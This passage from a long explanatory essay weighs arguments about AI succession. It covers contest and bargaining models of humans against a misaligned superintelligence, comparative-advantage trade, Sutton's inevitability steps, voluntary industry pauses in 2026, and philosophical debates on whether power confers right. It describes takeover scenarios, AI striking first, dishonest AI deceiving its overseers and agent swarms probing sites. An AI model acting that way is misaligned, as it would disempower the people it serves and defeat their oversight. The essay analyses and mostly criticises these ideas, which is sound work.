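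The percentage could also be either a share of resources or a chance of keeping all of them. A smaller human population could feed itself on 9% of the world's farmland, but a 9% chance of keeping all the farmland is a 91% chance of having none. Even a share helps only if it is large enough to live on, so people could lose everything that mattered to them and still have the fraction given by the formula.

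Several of Grace's objections also raise the question of what should count as capability. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Among people, money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty often matter more than intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can get drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to a society that has stored and shared other people's discoveries. Large-scale inventions also take many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

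The formula can account for humans' head start in resources, which can easily outweigh the AI's greater capability for a while. Suppose that the AI is 10 times as capable as humans at planning, but humans begin with 20 times as much land, money and legal authority as the AI, and that effective capability is planning ability multiplied by resources. Humans then have 20 units of effective capability to the AI's 10, and at r = 1 they keep two thirds.

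Humans' advantage may not last, because Grace is writing about systems somewhat more capable than the best human, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than that. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, so a large number of them could be more like Bob's society than like Alice. People could still refuse to let them own things, vote or hold office. That would help only as long as people kept refusing, and they might hand over decisions voluntarily, as in the argument from inferiority that AI Impacts lists.

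Grace's last objection is that the argument for catastrophe would also prove that corporations are about to destroy humanity. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite human ones and can do things that no individual can. They cause problems, but people mostly keep them under control. The comparison is a useful warning against abstract arguments. But a corporation needs employees and customers, and managers who poison the water supply are harmed by it too, whereas the pi calculator needs people only until it has machines that can do their work.

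### Could people live by trade?

Whether humans would lose a contest with a superintelligence matters less if it would rather trade with them. Economists have known since the early nineteenth century that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it is relatively good at, its comparative advantage.

Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence can make 1,000 meals or inspect 100 cables, while a person can make 2 meals or inspect 1 cable. The system is much faster at both tasks, but it gives up 10 meals for each cable it inspects, while the person gives up only 2. If the system trades the person 5 meals for each inspection, both are better off, because the person gets 5 meals for an hour's work instead of 2, and the system spends 18 seconds making those meals instead of 36 seconds inspecting the cable.

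The system gains little, however, and explaining the job and checking the result can easily take more time than delegating saves. If they take more than 18 seconds, the system does better to inspect the cable itself. People have the same problem with ants, which could be very useful for finding leaks in narrow pipes if anyone could tell them what to look for.

A more serious problem is that people need land and energy to stay alive. A tenant farmer might be able to pay €1,500 a year for a hectare on which the system could earn €20,000 with solar panels, so the landlord will let the field to the system. If this happens often enough, food becomes expensive because less land is left to grow it. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is still work worth paying the farmer for, such as inspecting cables, but the wages may no longer buy enough food to live on. Farm horses could still do useful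 work after the tractor arrived, but many no longer earned the cost of their feed.

A farmer who owns the hectare is much better off because he can rent it out for €20,000 and buy his food at the higher price. Human owners might even become very rich. But this depends on the system respecting their ownership when taking the land would cost less than renting it, and an indifferent system would respect it only while it benefited from doing so. One proposal is to make agreements that give AI systems rights of their own, so that they gain more from trade than from force.

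A related argument comes from how humans treat other species. People look after bees because crops need pollinating, though a far-sighted bee twelve thousand years ago might have feared that humans would wipe bees out. People mostly avoid jellyfish and take no notice of plankton. On this view, powerful creatures rarely destroy weaker ones, and greater capability should not change this, since it makes cooperation, avoidance and killing all easier.

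Relationships between species do show that extermination is not the obvious choice for every stronger party, but counting them is misleading because most species hardly compete with each other. Humans would be more like the animals in a forest that someone wants to farm than like plankton, and many such animals have done badly even though nobody disliked them. Greater capability also makes it easier to replace a helper. Farmers need bees because no available machine pollinates as cheaply, and a superintelligence would be better placed than any farmer to build one.

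Stock gives the most optimistic version of the argument. He thinks AI has little reason to compete for the Earth, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and space has plenty of room and energy. He also asks why AI would get rid of people, who are good, cheap servants and already work day and night to build it power stations, chips and data centres.

An AI might not need human servants for long. Stock himself imagines people training robots to do everything that humans now do, and he concedes that an AI that grew tired of people could easily remove them once they depended on it for everything. He is more convincing when he argues that the Earth might not be worth a fight to an AI that could leave for space. But the AI would have to build its first rockets and power stations here, and it would keep using the Earth's resources for as long as they were easier to reach than those in space.

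### Would the two sides fight or bargain?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein considers AI with broadly human capabilities, which would be strong enough to fight but not certain to win. He uses a bargaining model of war that, according to The Debrief, comes from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. In this model, because war harms both sides, two rational opponents should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

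If the disputed resources are worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and humans have a 30% chance of winning everything, then war gives humans an expected 20 and the AI an expected 60. Any deal that gives humans between 20 and 40 is better for both than war. But no deal is possible if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. Humans who think their chances are even will demand at least 40, and an AI that puts those chances at 5% will offer at most 15. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently.

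He also expects promises to be unreliable. If the AI is growing stronger, it may sincerely offer humans 30 today but could take most of that back next year. Humans who foresee this have a reason to fight while they still can, which gives an AI that expects them to attack a reason to strike first. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is more hopeful about avoiding conflicts between AI systems, which might let their rivals inspect copies of them to prove that they will keep their word. People cannot offer copies of their minds, and they would struggle to understand a copy of a superintelligence.

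With a system far beyond human capability, war could be quite unlikely and humans could still lose nearly everything in a peaceful settlement. If the stakes are worth 100 and humans have only a 1% chance of winning a war, they would expect to lose more than they gained by fighting, so they would accept a settlement that gave them nothing. If the AI expected war losses of 10, it would concede at most 11 to avoid fighting, and if it expected losses of only 1, it would concede at most 2.

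### What if the stronger party wanted what people want?

Steps 2 and 3 assume that humans and the superintelligence are on opposite sides. An aligned system would instead use its capability for human purposes. If people had an aligned AI ten times as capable as they are, and faced a misaligned AI as capable as their ally, they would have 11 units against 10 in the contest formula, assuming the two allies' capabilities simply add up. At r = 1, they would get 52% instead of the 9% they would get alone.

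The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no adult on his side. He has to choose a manager from the many adults who want the job. An honest one could run the company very well for him, even though he knows nothing about business. But he has only interviews and references to go on, and a dishonest candidate will know what to say. The adults' greater capability makes it harder for him to choose well, but does not by itself make him lose.

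The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that a big enough gap in capability would cause trouble even if the more capable side were honest. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* presents short fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow made serve them. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, as the ants would want, but do nothing when a disease arrives, because ants have no concept of disease and never asked for help with it. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters in enormous farms and release them there.

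Safer instructions are less useful. Humans who may only give the ants information cannot explain an infection to them. Those who may only take actions an ant would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot develop a medicine. Humans with more freedom protect the ants with laboratories on Mars, but treat the anthill as sacred and never let the ants leave the Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to determine what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants.

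The comparison with ants makes alignment look worse than it should in one respect, because people, unlike ants, can say that they want to go on living or ask for a medicine without knowing how it works. Conitzer allows that some of his scenarios may be tolerable. Compared with the pi calculator, a superintelligence that kept people safe and left their towns alone would be a very good result. But if it decided what they would have wanted on every question they could not understand, they would be disempowered, even if it treated them kindly.

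Conitzer also considers a smaller gap, in which a talented person could nearly follow a superintelligence on any one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still take a useful part in decisions. He doubts that AI would stop so close to human ability, since humans appeared only recently and have probably not come near the limits of intelligence. He finds it more plausible that people could keep learning with help from AI, but this would be enough only if nothing important were permanently beyond a human brain. He notes that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after developing it.

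## If succession is inevitable, is that a reason to accept it?

Richard Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable mentions neither war nor misalignment. When Patel interviewed him in September 2025, Sutton, a Turing Award winner for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave it in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
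2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that control will pass either to AI or to humans whom AI has enhanced. The second possibility makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if people gradually improved their own brains and no separate machine ever took control from them.

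Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession. He thinks building an intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which dust gave way to stars, then planets, then life, and now designed beings. He says people can already make new intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers who understood it could change it as they liked. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose whether to celebrate AI systems as their offspring or be horrified by them as strangers, though he found it odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

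He is less fatalistic than this suggests. He accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, and he wants any change to be voluntary. But an inevitable change does not seem voluntary, because people can only volunteer for something they could refuse. Perhaps he means that each person could refuse to take part, even though humanity as a whole could not prevent the change. A good succession would then have to leave room for the people who refused.

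Patel accepted all four steps but not the cheerful attitude toward succession. He pointed out that people would be alarmed to learn the next generation would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human. Calling AI systems offspring therefore does not settle whether to trust them with power. Sutton replied that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was pretty bad. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have had good reason to want the tsar gone and still wanted to know what would replace him.

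Patel would treat AI much as sensible parents treat their children. They try to raise a daughter to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning her whole career. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel did not think so, but said that parents have always given their children a good education anyway.

### Testing the four steps

Step 1 is true in that there is no world government, but people can agree to prevent one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments that disagreed about much else stopped nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement about AI would be harder to reach, because manufacturers could replace those chemicals at a bearable cost, while a superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

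Sutton also opposes the most direct way of making step 1 false. In his abstract he advises against centralised control based on fear or safety, and favours decentralised cooperation. He may be right that a world authority would be dangerous, and many people who fear AI would agree. But that danger would be a reason not to prevent succession by that method, and would not show that nobody could.

Step 2 is probably true if researchers have long enough, because brains exist and consist of ordinary matter, but it includes no timeline. Sutton thinks that large language models, the basis of today's leading AI systems, are the wrong place to start because they learn to mimic people rather than learning from the results of their own actions. Succession may not require step 2, though. Companies have built very capable systems without fully understanding them, and might build a superintelligence the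 same way. People would then have handed over power without gaining the understanding that Sutton wants them to be proud of.

Step 3 is a forecast about what people will choose to do, and it is more plausible over a long period than a short one. Suppose the chance of someone building a superintelligence is 2% each year. The chance that it happens within a century is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If laws and treaties reduced the yearly chance to 0.5%, the chance within a century would be about 39%. Over ten thousand years it is practically certain at either rate, so someone could call superintelligence inevitable either way. But the average wait would be 50 years at the higher rate and 200 at the lower, and most people alive today would care a great deal about the difference.

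Whether step 4 is true by definition depends on what Sutton means by intelligence. He told Patel that he likes the definition by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If intelligence were the whole of that ability, rather than just the computational part, step 4 would be close to true by definition, because the most intelligent party would be whichever was best at getting what it wanted. But then nobody could tell who was more intelligent until one side had won, and a dim person who inherited a billion dollars would count as highly intelligent because the money would help them achieve their goals.

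McCarthy's word "computational" avoids this problem by leaving out money, legal rights and allies. Step 4 then becomes a factual claim that better thinking will eventually outweigh all three. Whether it will depends on how decisive an advantage in capability is (the unknown *r* in the contest formula), what the most intelligent party wants, and what others allow it to own. A brilliant accountant can manage a widow's estate for thirty years without owning any of it, because the money is legally hers and she can dismiss him, though she is less safe once she can no longer follow the accounts.

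The computer scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas raised a different objection when he and Sutton appeared together in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is too strong, since humans have hunted many animals to extinction, and step 4 requires only that the less intelligent lose power. The panel also agreed that although technology can seem to advance along a fixed path, history contains many unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. This point is more damaging to the inevitability argument.

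Sutton's steps make succession likely if people keep competing to build more capable systems and let those systems acquire power. Both conditions depend on human decisions.

### Can anyone slow development down?

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company said that the industry should slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (known as recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

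Amodei thought the calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models were capable enough to learn from, he believed even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

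OpenAI had already paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Later that month the Associated Press reported a broader pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. President Donald Trump, by contrast, promised never to stifle AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*; Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). His government nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

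On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no safety incident prompted it. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

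Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The one piece of supporting evidence it finds is that Anthropic had already told investors in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk, that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. So the delay probably happened, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if slowing down meant losing a major product.

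Six weeks is also short compared with the one or two extra years that Amodei hopes for. A company would need almost nine such delays to gain even one year. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, though, in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right about the size of that lead, American companies could slow down together for some months without being overtaken. A delay of several years would probably need China's cooperation too.

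Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from the technology. But he argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes one possible limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

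The objections that a pause is undesirable and that it is infeasible need separate answers. The first, if true, is a reason not to try a pause even if it would work. If a pause is infeasible, that is probably because rivals would not comply and inspectors could not detect violations, which would also make a speed limit hard to enforce. A government that could enforce a 90-day wait would have solved part of the problem of enforcing a longer one, although rivals would gain more by cheating on the longer wait.

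Others want to go further. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and thinks its safety standard is woefully inadequate. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but also said that building smarter AI was imperative.

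By early December 2026, companies had shown that they could voluntarily pause their work for weeks. Nobody had shown that the whole industry could slow down for years, and no attempt to force it to by law had yet succeeded or failed. This evidence doesn't justify confidence that superintelligence can't be prevented, or that someone will prevent it.

### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

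A company's decision to slow down depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two companies agree that it would be best if both slowed down, but each fears slowing down alone. The numbers below show how good each result would be for the first company.

| First company | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 | 2 |

If the first company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will slow down, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. If both companies believe that the race is inevitable, both will race, and each will see the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

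In this example, a credible promise or an outside inspector could change the result without changing what either company wants. But if each company cared most about winning, so that racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the other company did. Reassurance would not help then, though a law with penalties might. Amodei's proposals cover both cases, since the evaluators would reassure the companies and the law would compel them.

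### From "will" to "should"

Like the factual part of the argument for acceptance, Sutton's four steps contain no claim about what people should do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Sutton needs another premise to conclude that people should be proud of succession.

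Few people would accept in other cases that they should embrace whatever is inevitable. Every child will eventually be ill, but parents don't have to be glad about it. Sutton also offers other reasons for embracing succession, such as the advance of knowledge and the place of designed minds in the history of the universe. Those reasons would have to show that succession is good, and they would be just as strong or weak if people could easily prevent it.

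If succession is inevitable, that may be a reason to resign ourselves to it, but it is not a reason to endorse it. Many philosophers hold that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. On that view, if nobody could prevent succession, nobody would have a duty to prevent it. Similarly, a lifeguard who cannot reach a drowning swimmer has no duty to save him. But nobody would expect her to approve of his death, and she should still call an ambulance in case she is mistaken.

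Inevitability would not make succession permissible, because people can be wronged by something that was bound to happen. If a man leaves his bicycle unlocked on a street full of thieves, somebody will almost certainly steal it, but the thief still wrongs him.

AI companies face a similar temptation to excuse themselves. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to begin it. If ten companies all reason this way, each can truthfully say that the other nine would have gone ahead anyway, but the one that builds the system can still be asked why it did.

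### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers gave the name "lazy argument" to an argument that seemed to make all effort pointless. Cicero gives a version in *On Fate*. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated to die, he will die either way. So he has no reason to call a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that some events are fated only together with others. If a man is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it would be absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover because he calls the doctor, in which case his choice is one of the causes through which fate works.

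The same reply applies to succession. Sutton admits that it could go well or badly, and the outcome will presumably depend on what people do beforehand. A system that treated people kindly and the pi calculator would both count as succession, but a farmer would have good reason to prefer the first. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionists blur this difference by defending the mild claim that some kind of succession may happen one day and even be desirable, then acting as though they had shown that the kinds most likely by default are good.

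Effort can also be worthwhile when the worst outcome is nearly certain. Suppose that there is a 99% chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone, and that some safety measure would reduce this to 98.9%. With 8 billion people alive, the measure would save

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000

lives in expectation. It would save the same number if it reduced the risk from 5% to 4.9%, because only the size of the reduction matters. Someone who says that disaster is 99% certain has therefore given no reason to do nothing. To make effort pointless, he would have to show that nothing anyone did could change the figure.

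This calculation does not show that any particular safety measure would do more good than harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million deaths that it could have prevented, compared with the 8 million lives that the safety measure would save. A six-week delay would result in about 700,000. Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction, and a badly chosen safety measure could increase that risk. These are good reasons to compare measures carefully, but poor reasons to give up, since they all assume that people's choices make a difference.

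### What the Stoics would have accepted

Epictetus, a later follower of Chrysippus, might seem to offer better support for accepting succession. His *Handbook* begins by separating what is in people's power, such as their judgements, desires and efforts, from what is not, such as their health, property and reputation. He thought people would be calmer and freer if they cared only about what is in their power. Sutton gave Patel similar advice. He said that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that they have much more control over their own goals and families than over the future of the universe.

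But Epictetus counted a person's own actions among the things in his power. A programmer cannot decide whether humanity survives, but she can decide whether to work on a system she considers dangerous, and a citizen can decide how to vote. People can also do together what none of them could do alone. One worker can rarely change working hours by refusing to work, but all the workers in a factory sometimes can. If each worker considered only what he could do alone, they might all wrongly conclude that nothing could be done.

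In his *Discourses*, Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that as long as he does not know what will happen, he will pursue the things that suit human nature, such as health. He would want to be ill only if he knew he was fated to be. The Stoics could want even illness because they believed a wise god had arranged the world for the best. Someone with an argument about the future of AI in four plausible steps does not know what is fated. Even if he did, he would have no reason to want it without the Stoics' faith in providence.

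### Why resignation attracts people

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she described the AI developer who was resigned to people permanently losing control and saw nowhere else for humanity to go. She wrote that he spoke of this as casually as if stating a fact about the tides. She found that such talk was not unusual there, and that many people considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. Many also put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more.

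That background makes the developer's attitude easier to understand, since he was comparing disempowerment with death, and disempowerment is better. But unlike the tides, the thing he said "we" could not stop was one he was helping to build. He may have been right that someone else would do his job if he left, but companies or a government might be able to do more than one employee can.

Teslo does not treat forecasts by people in the industry as authoritative, because she thinks being close to a technology does not help much in predicting its effect on society. But she considers their beliefs sincere and rejects the suggestion that they are marketing.

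*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Jan Kulveit, attributes the appeal of successionist beliefs to the distress they relieve. People find it painful to hold conflicting beliefs, and Kulveit thinks AI gives them many. Someone may believe that technology generally makes life better, but that AI may make human achievements pointless or kill everyone. She may also want to be on the winning side of history. If she decides that succession is both inevitable and good, she no longer has to grieve or feel guilty, and she can see her obsolescence as destiny rather than defeat. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve distress in this way to spread whether or not they are true.

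He offers no measurements to show that people come to hold the view this way. The explanation fits the resignation of Teslo's developer fairly well, except that the developer was not comforted enough to call the outcome good.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about the spread of concern for AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping worries about beliefs in doom. Someone writing that essay could point out that frightening predictions attract attention, and that people who believe the world is in danger can see themselves as among the few trying to save it. Fear also comes easily to animals whose ancestors survived by running from harmless noises as well as real predators.

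Neither explanation shows that the belief it explains is false. A hypochondriac may have cancer, and a man who finds it comforting to think that his house is safe from floods may live on a hill. But such explanations can reduce the weight that other people give to someone's conviction. If AI developers would believe that succession is inevitable whether or not it was, because the belief makes their work easier to bear, then the fact that many of them believe it is poor evidence for it. The same goes for the number of people who are afraid. Sutton's four steps are unaffected, because anyone can check them without knowing how Sutton feels about his work.

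## Does greater capability give a right to prevail?

Even if nobody could stop a superintelligence from overriding human purposes, it might not have the right to do so. Sutton has reportedly asked why a smarter and more powerful AI shouldn't prevail, which suggests that its power might be enough to give it that right. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza made the boldest argument for this view.

Spinoza argued in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that every individual thing has a right to do whatever it can do. He wrote that nature makes big fish eat small ones, so they do it by "sovereign natural right". He applied this to people too, including fools and madmen as well as the wise. On this view, the pi calculator would have a right to all the farmland it could take.

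Spinoza meant this as a claim about what is permissible, not as praise for the strong. He thought that God was nature itself and not a lawgiver outside it, so there was no higher law for a fish or a king to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* explains that someone acts by right, in his sense, if nothing makes the action impermissible. His account implies that Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztecs by right, but not that conquering them was the right thing to do. Similarly, a driver in a desert without traffic laws may drive at any speed, even a foolish one.

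The weaker side has rights of the same kind. Spinoza imagines that a robber forces him to promise to hand over his goods. Because his right extends as far as his power, he may pretend to agree and then trick the robber. The farmers would have as much right to cut the pi calculator's cables as it had to lay them, if they were able to. Spinoza wrote that even a king keeps his right to command only while he has the power to enforce it.

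Spinoza judged actions by whether they helped a being preserve itself and increase its power. By that standard, losing control of their own future would be bad for humans, however much right the superintelligence had. Someone who wants people to accept that loss can take from Spinoza only the claim that no law of the universe forbids it, and Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with that claim.

### Callicles, Melos and the robber's pistol

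Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, goes further than Spinoza. He says that the weak majority make laws and praise equality to frighten the strong out of taking more than their share. He thinks nature shows that abler people ought to have more than feebler ones. His evidence comes from animals and from conquerors such as the Persian king Xerxes, though Xerxes' invasion of Greece failed.

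Socrates replies that the many are stronger together than any one strong man. If strength makes something right, the laws that the many impose, including those about equality, are right by nature. Callicles agrees to each step, but then says that by the stronger he meant the wiser, and that one wise man should rule ten thousand fools and have more than they do.

The second version suits a superintelligence better, because it might be both wiser and stronger than ten thousand people together. Socrates answers this version with the example of a group that shares a supply of food. One of them is a doctor, who knows best how much each person should eat, so it makes sense to let him divide the food. It doesn't follow that he should eat the most, and if he is the frailest he should perhaps eat the least. A superintelligence might likewise be the best manager of a power station without being entitled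 to any of the electricity.

In 416 BC Athens sent an army to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. According to Thucydides, in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian envoys did not claim that Athens deserved the island. They said that questions of right arise only "between equals in power", and that otherwise the strong take what they can and the weak have to accept it. They added that Athens had not made this law, and that anyone else with its power would do the same. The Melians answered that Athens had an interest in preserving fairness, because it might one day be defeated and need fair treatment itself. The Athenians took the town, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Twelve years later they lost the war and feared the same fate, but Sparta spared them.

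The Melians' argument might have some influence on a superintelligence that expected to meet a stronger one, such as its own successor. A system that was sure it would always be the strongest could ignore the argument. The Athenian envoys' speech mainly describes how powerful states behave. If the description is accurate, it gave the Melians a reason to expect defeat, but it did not show that Athens was entitled to the island.

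In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau objected to the phrase "the right of the strongest". He called force a physical power and could not see what moral effect it could have. People yield to force out of necessity or, at most, prudence, and neither makes yielding a duty. If force did create right, he argued, the right would pass to whoever had the greater force, so anyone able to overthrow the strongest would have the right to do so. The duty to obey would last only as long as people were unable to disobey.

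Rousseau imagines a robber surprising him at the edge of a wood. The robber's pistol is a power, and it forces Rousseau to hand over his purse, but he would have no moral duty to hand it over if he could keep it. To readers who believed that all power comes from God, Rousseau replied that all sickness does too, and nobody thinks this forbids them to call a doctor.

Spinoza would also let the traveller hide the purse, so the two philosophers disagree more about the meaning of "right" than about what people may do. Permission, the belief that nobody is wronged if humans lose, needs more than Spinoza's kind of right. The café owner who lost her customers to a rival admits that he was entitled to open because they both trade under the same rules. Those rules would also have forbidden him to burn down her café, even if his coffee was better.

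### Evolution and physics as moral guides

Some people who want AI to advance quickly appeal to physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the ideas behind effective accelerationism. Beff Jezos is the online name of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The notes begin with a theory, associated with the physicist Jeremy England, that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy from its surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord see life, intelligence and capitalism as later products of this tendency, and expect higher forms of intelligence to spread because such forms are better at finding resources.

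They conclude from this that people should help the process along. They write that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds could just as well run on chips as in brains.

The physics is speculative, but the conclusion would not follow even if the physics were right. A fire in a library uses up energy much faster than the readers did, yet nobody thinks firefighters are wrong to put it out. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the conclusion look easier to reach by changing a word. It first describes a tendency to turn useful energy into entropy, which roughly means spreading the energy out until nobody can use it, but later describes a tendency to turn it into "utility". Entropy can increase without making anyone better off. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who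 could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back.

One of the better arguments in the notes is that people find good uses for a new technology more reliably through competition than through central planning. This may well be true of many technologies, but it is a claim about what benefits civilisation, so people who expect a superintelligence to end human civilisation can accept it for every other technology.

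In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, criticized the habit of drawing moral lessons from evolution. He argued that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution may explain how people came to have both good and bad tendencies, he said, but it gives them no new reason to prefer the good ones. He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best", and pointed out that if the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae.

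Huxley concluded that society makes moral progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, including the struggle for existence, rather than by imitating it. Leslie Stephen replied that August in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, where he feared that people who fought the universe might lose. His worry is sensible, but it doesn't answer Huxley's point about who should win.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made Huxley's point more precise in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He criticised Herbert Spencer for treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better", which resembles the jump from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about. According to Moore, the survival of the fittest means only the survival of the fittest to survive. He mentions the belief that Europeans were a higher race because they had tended to outlive Native Americans, and adds, "We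 can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

Moore allowed that more evolved things might be better. Finding out would require a separate inquiry into what is good, and anyone who had finished that inquiry would hardly need evolution as a guide. Fitness depends on the environment, and in a colder world lichens might be the fittest. If a superintelligence displaced humanity, this would show that it was fitter to survive in a world full of data centres, not that it was better.

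### The argument from animals

People who reject the right of the stronger still use it, or something like it, at dinner. Spinoza did so openly in his *Ethics*, where he dismissed laws against slaughtering animals as superstition. He accepted that animals feel, but because he thought rights depend on power, he concluded that humans have far greater rights over animals than animals have over humans. A more powerful being could reason in the same way about humans:

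1. Humans may use animals for human purposes because humans have greater capacities.
2. A superintelligence would stand to humans as humans stand to animals.
3. So a superintelligence may use humans for its own purposes.

Anyone who eats bacon and rejects the conclusion has to find a fault in the first two steps.

Step 2 depends on which capacities matter. A superintelligence by definition far exceeds humans in thinking and planning, but a chess program far exceeds them at chess, and nobody thinks the program matters more than they do. People who think humans matter more than pigs usually also have in mind friendships, hopes for the future and a sense of right and wrong. The pi calculator may have none of these and may feel nothing at all, even if it is as far above humans in planning as humans are above pigs.

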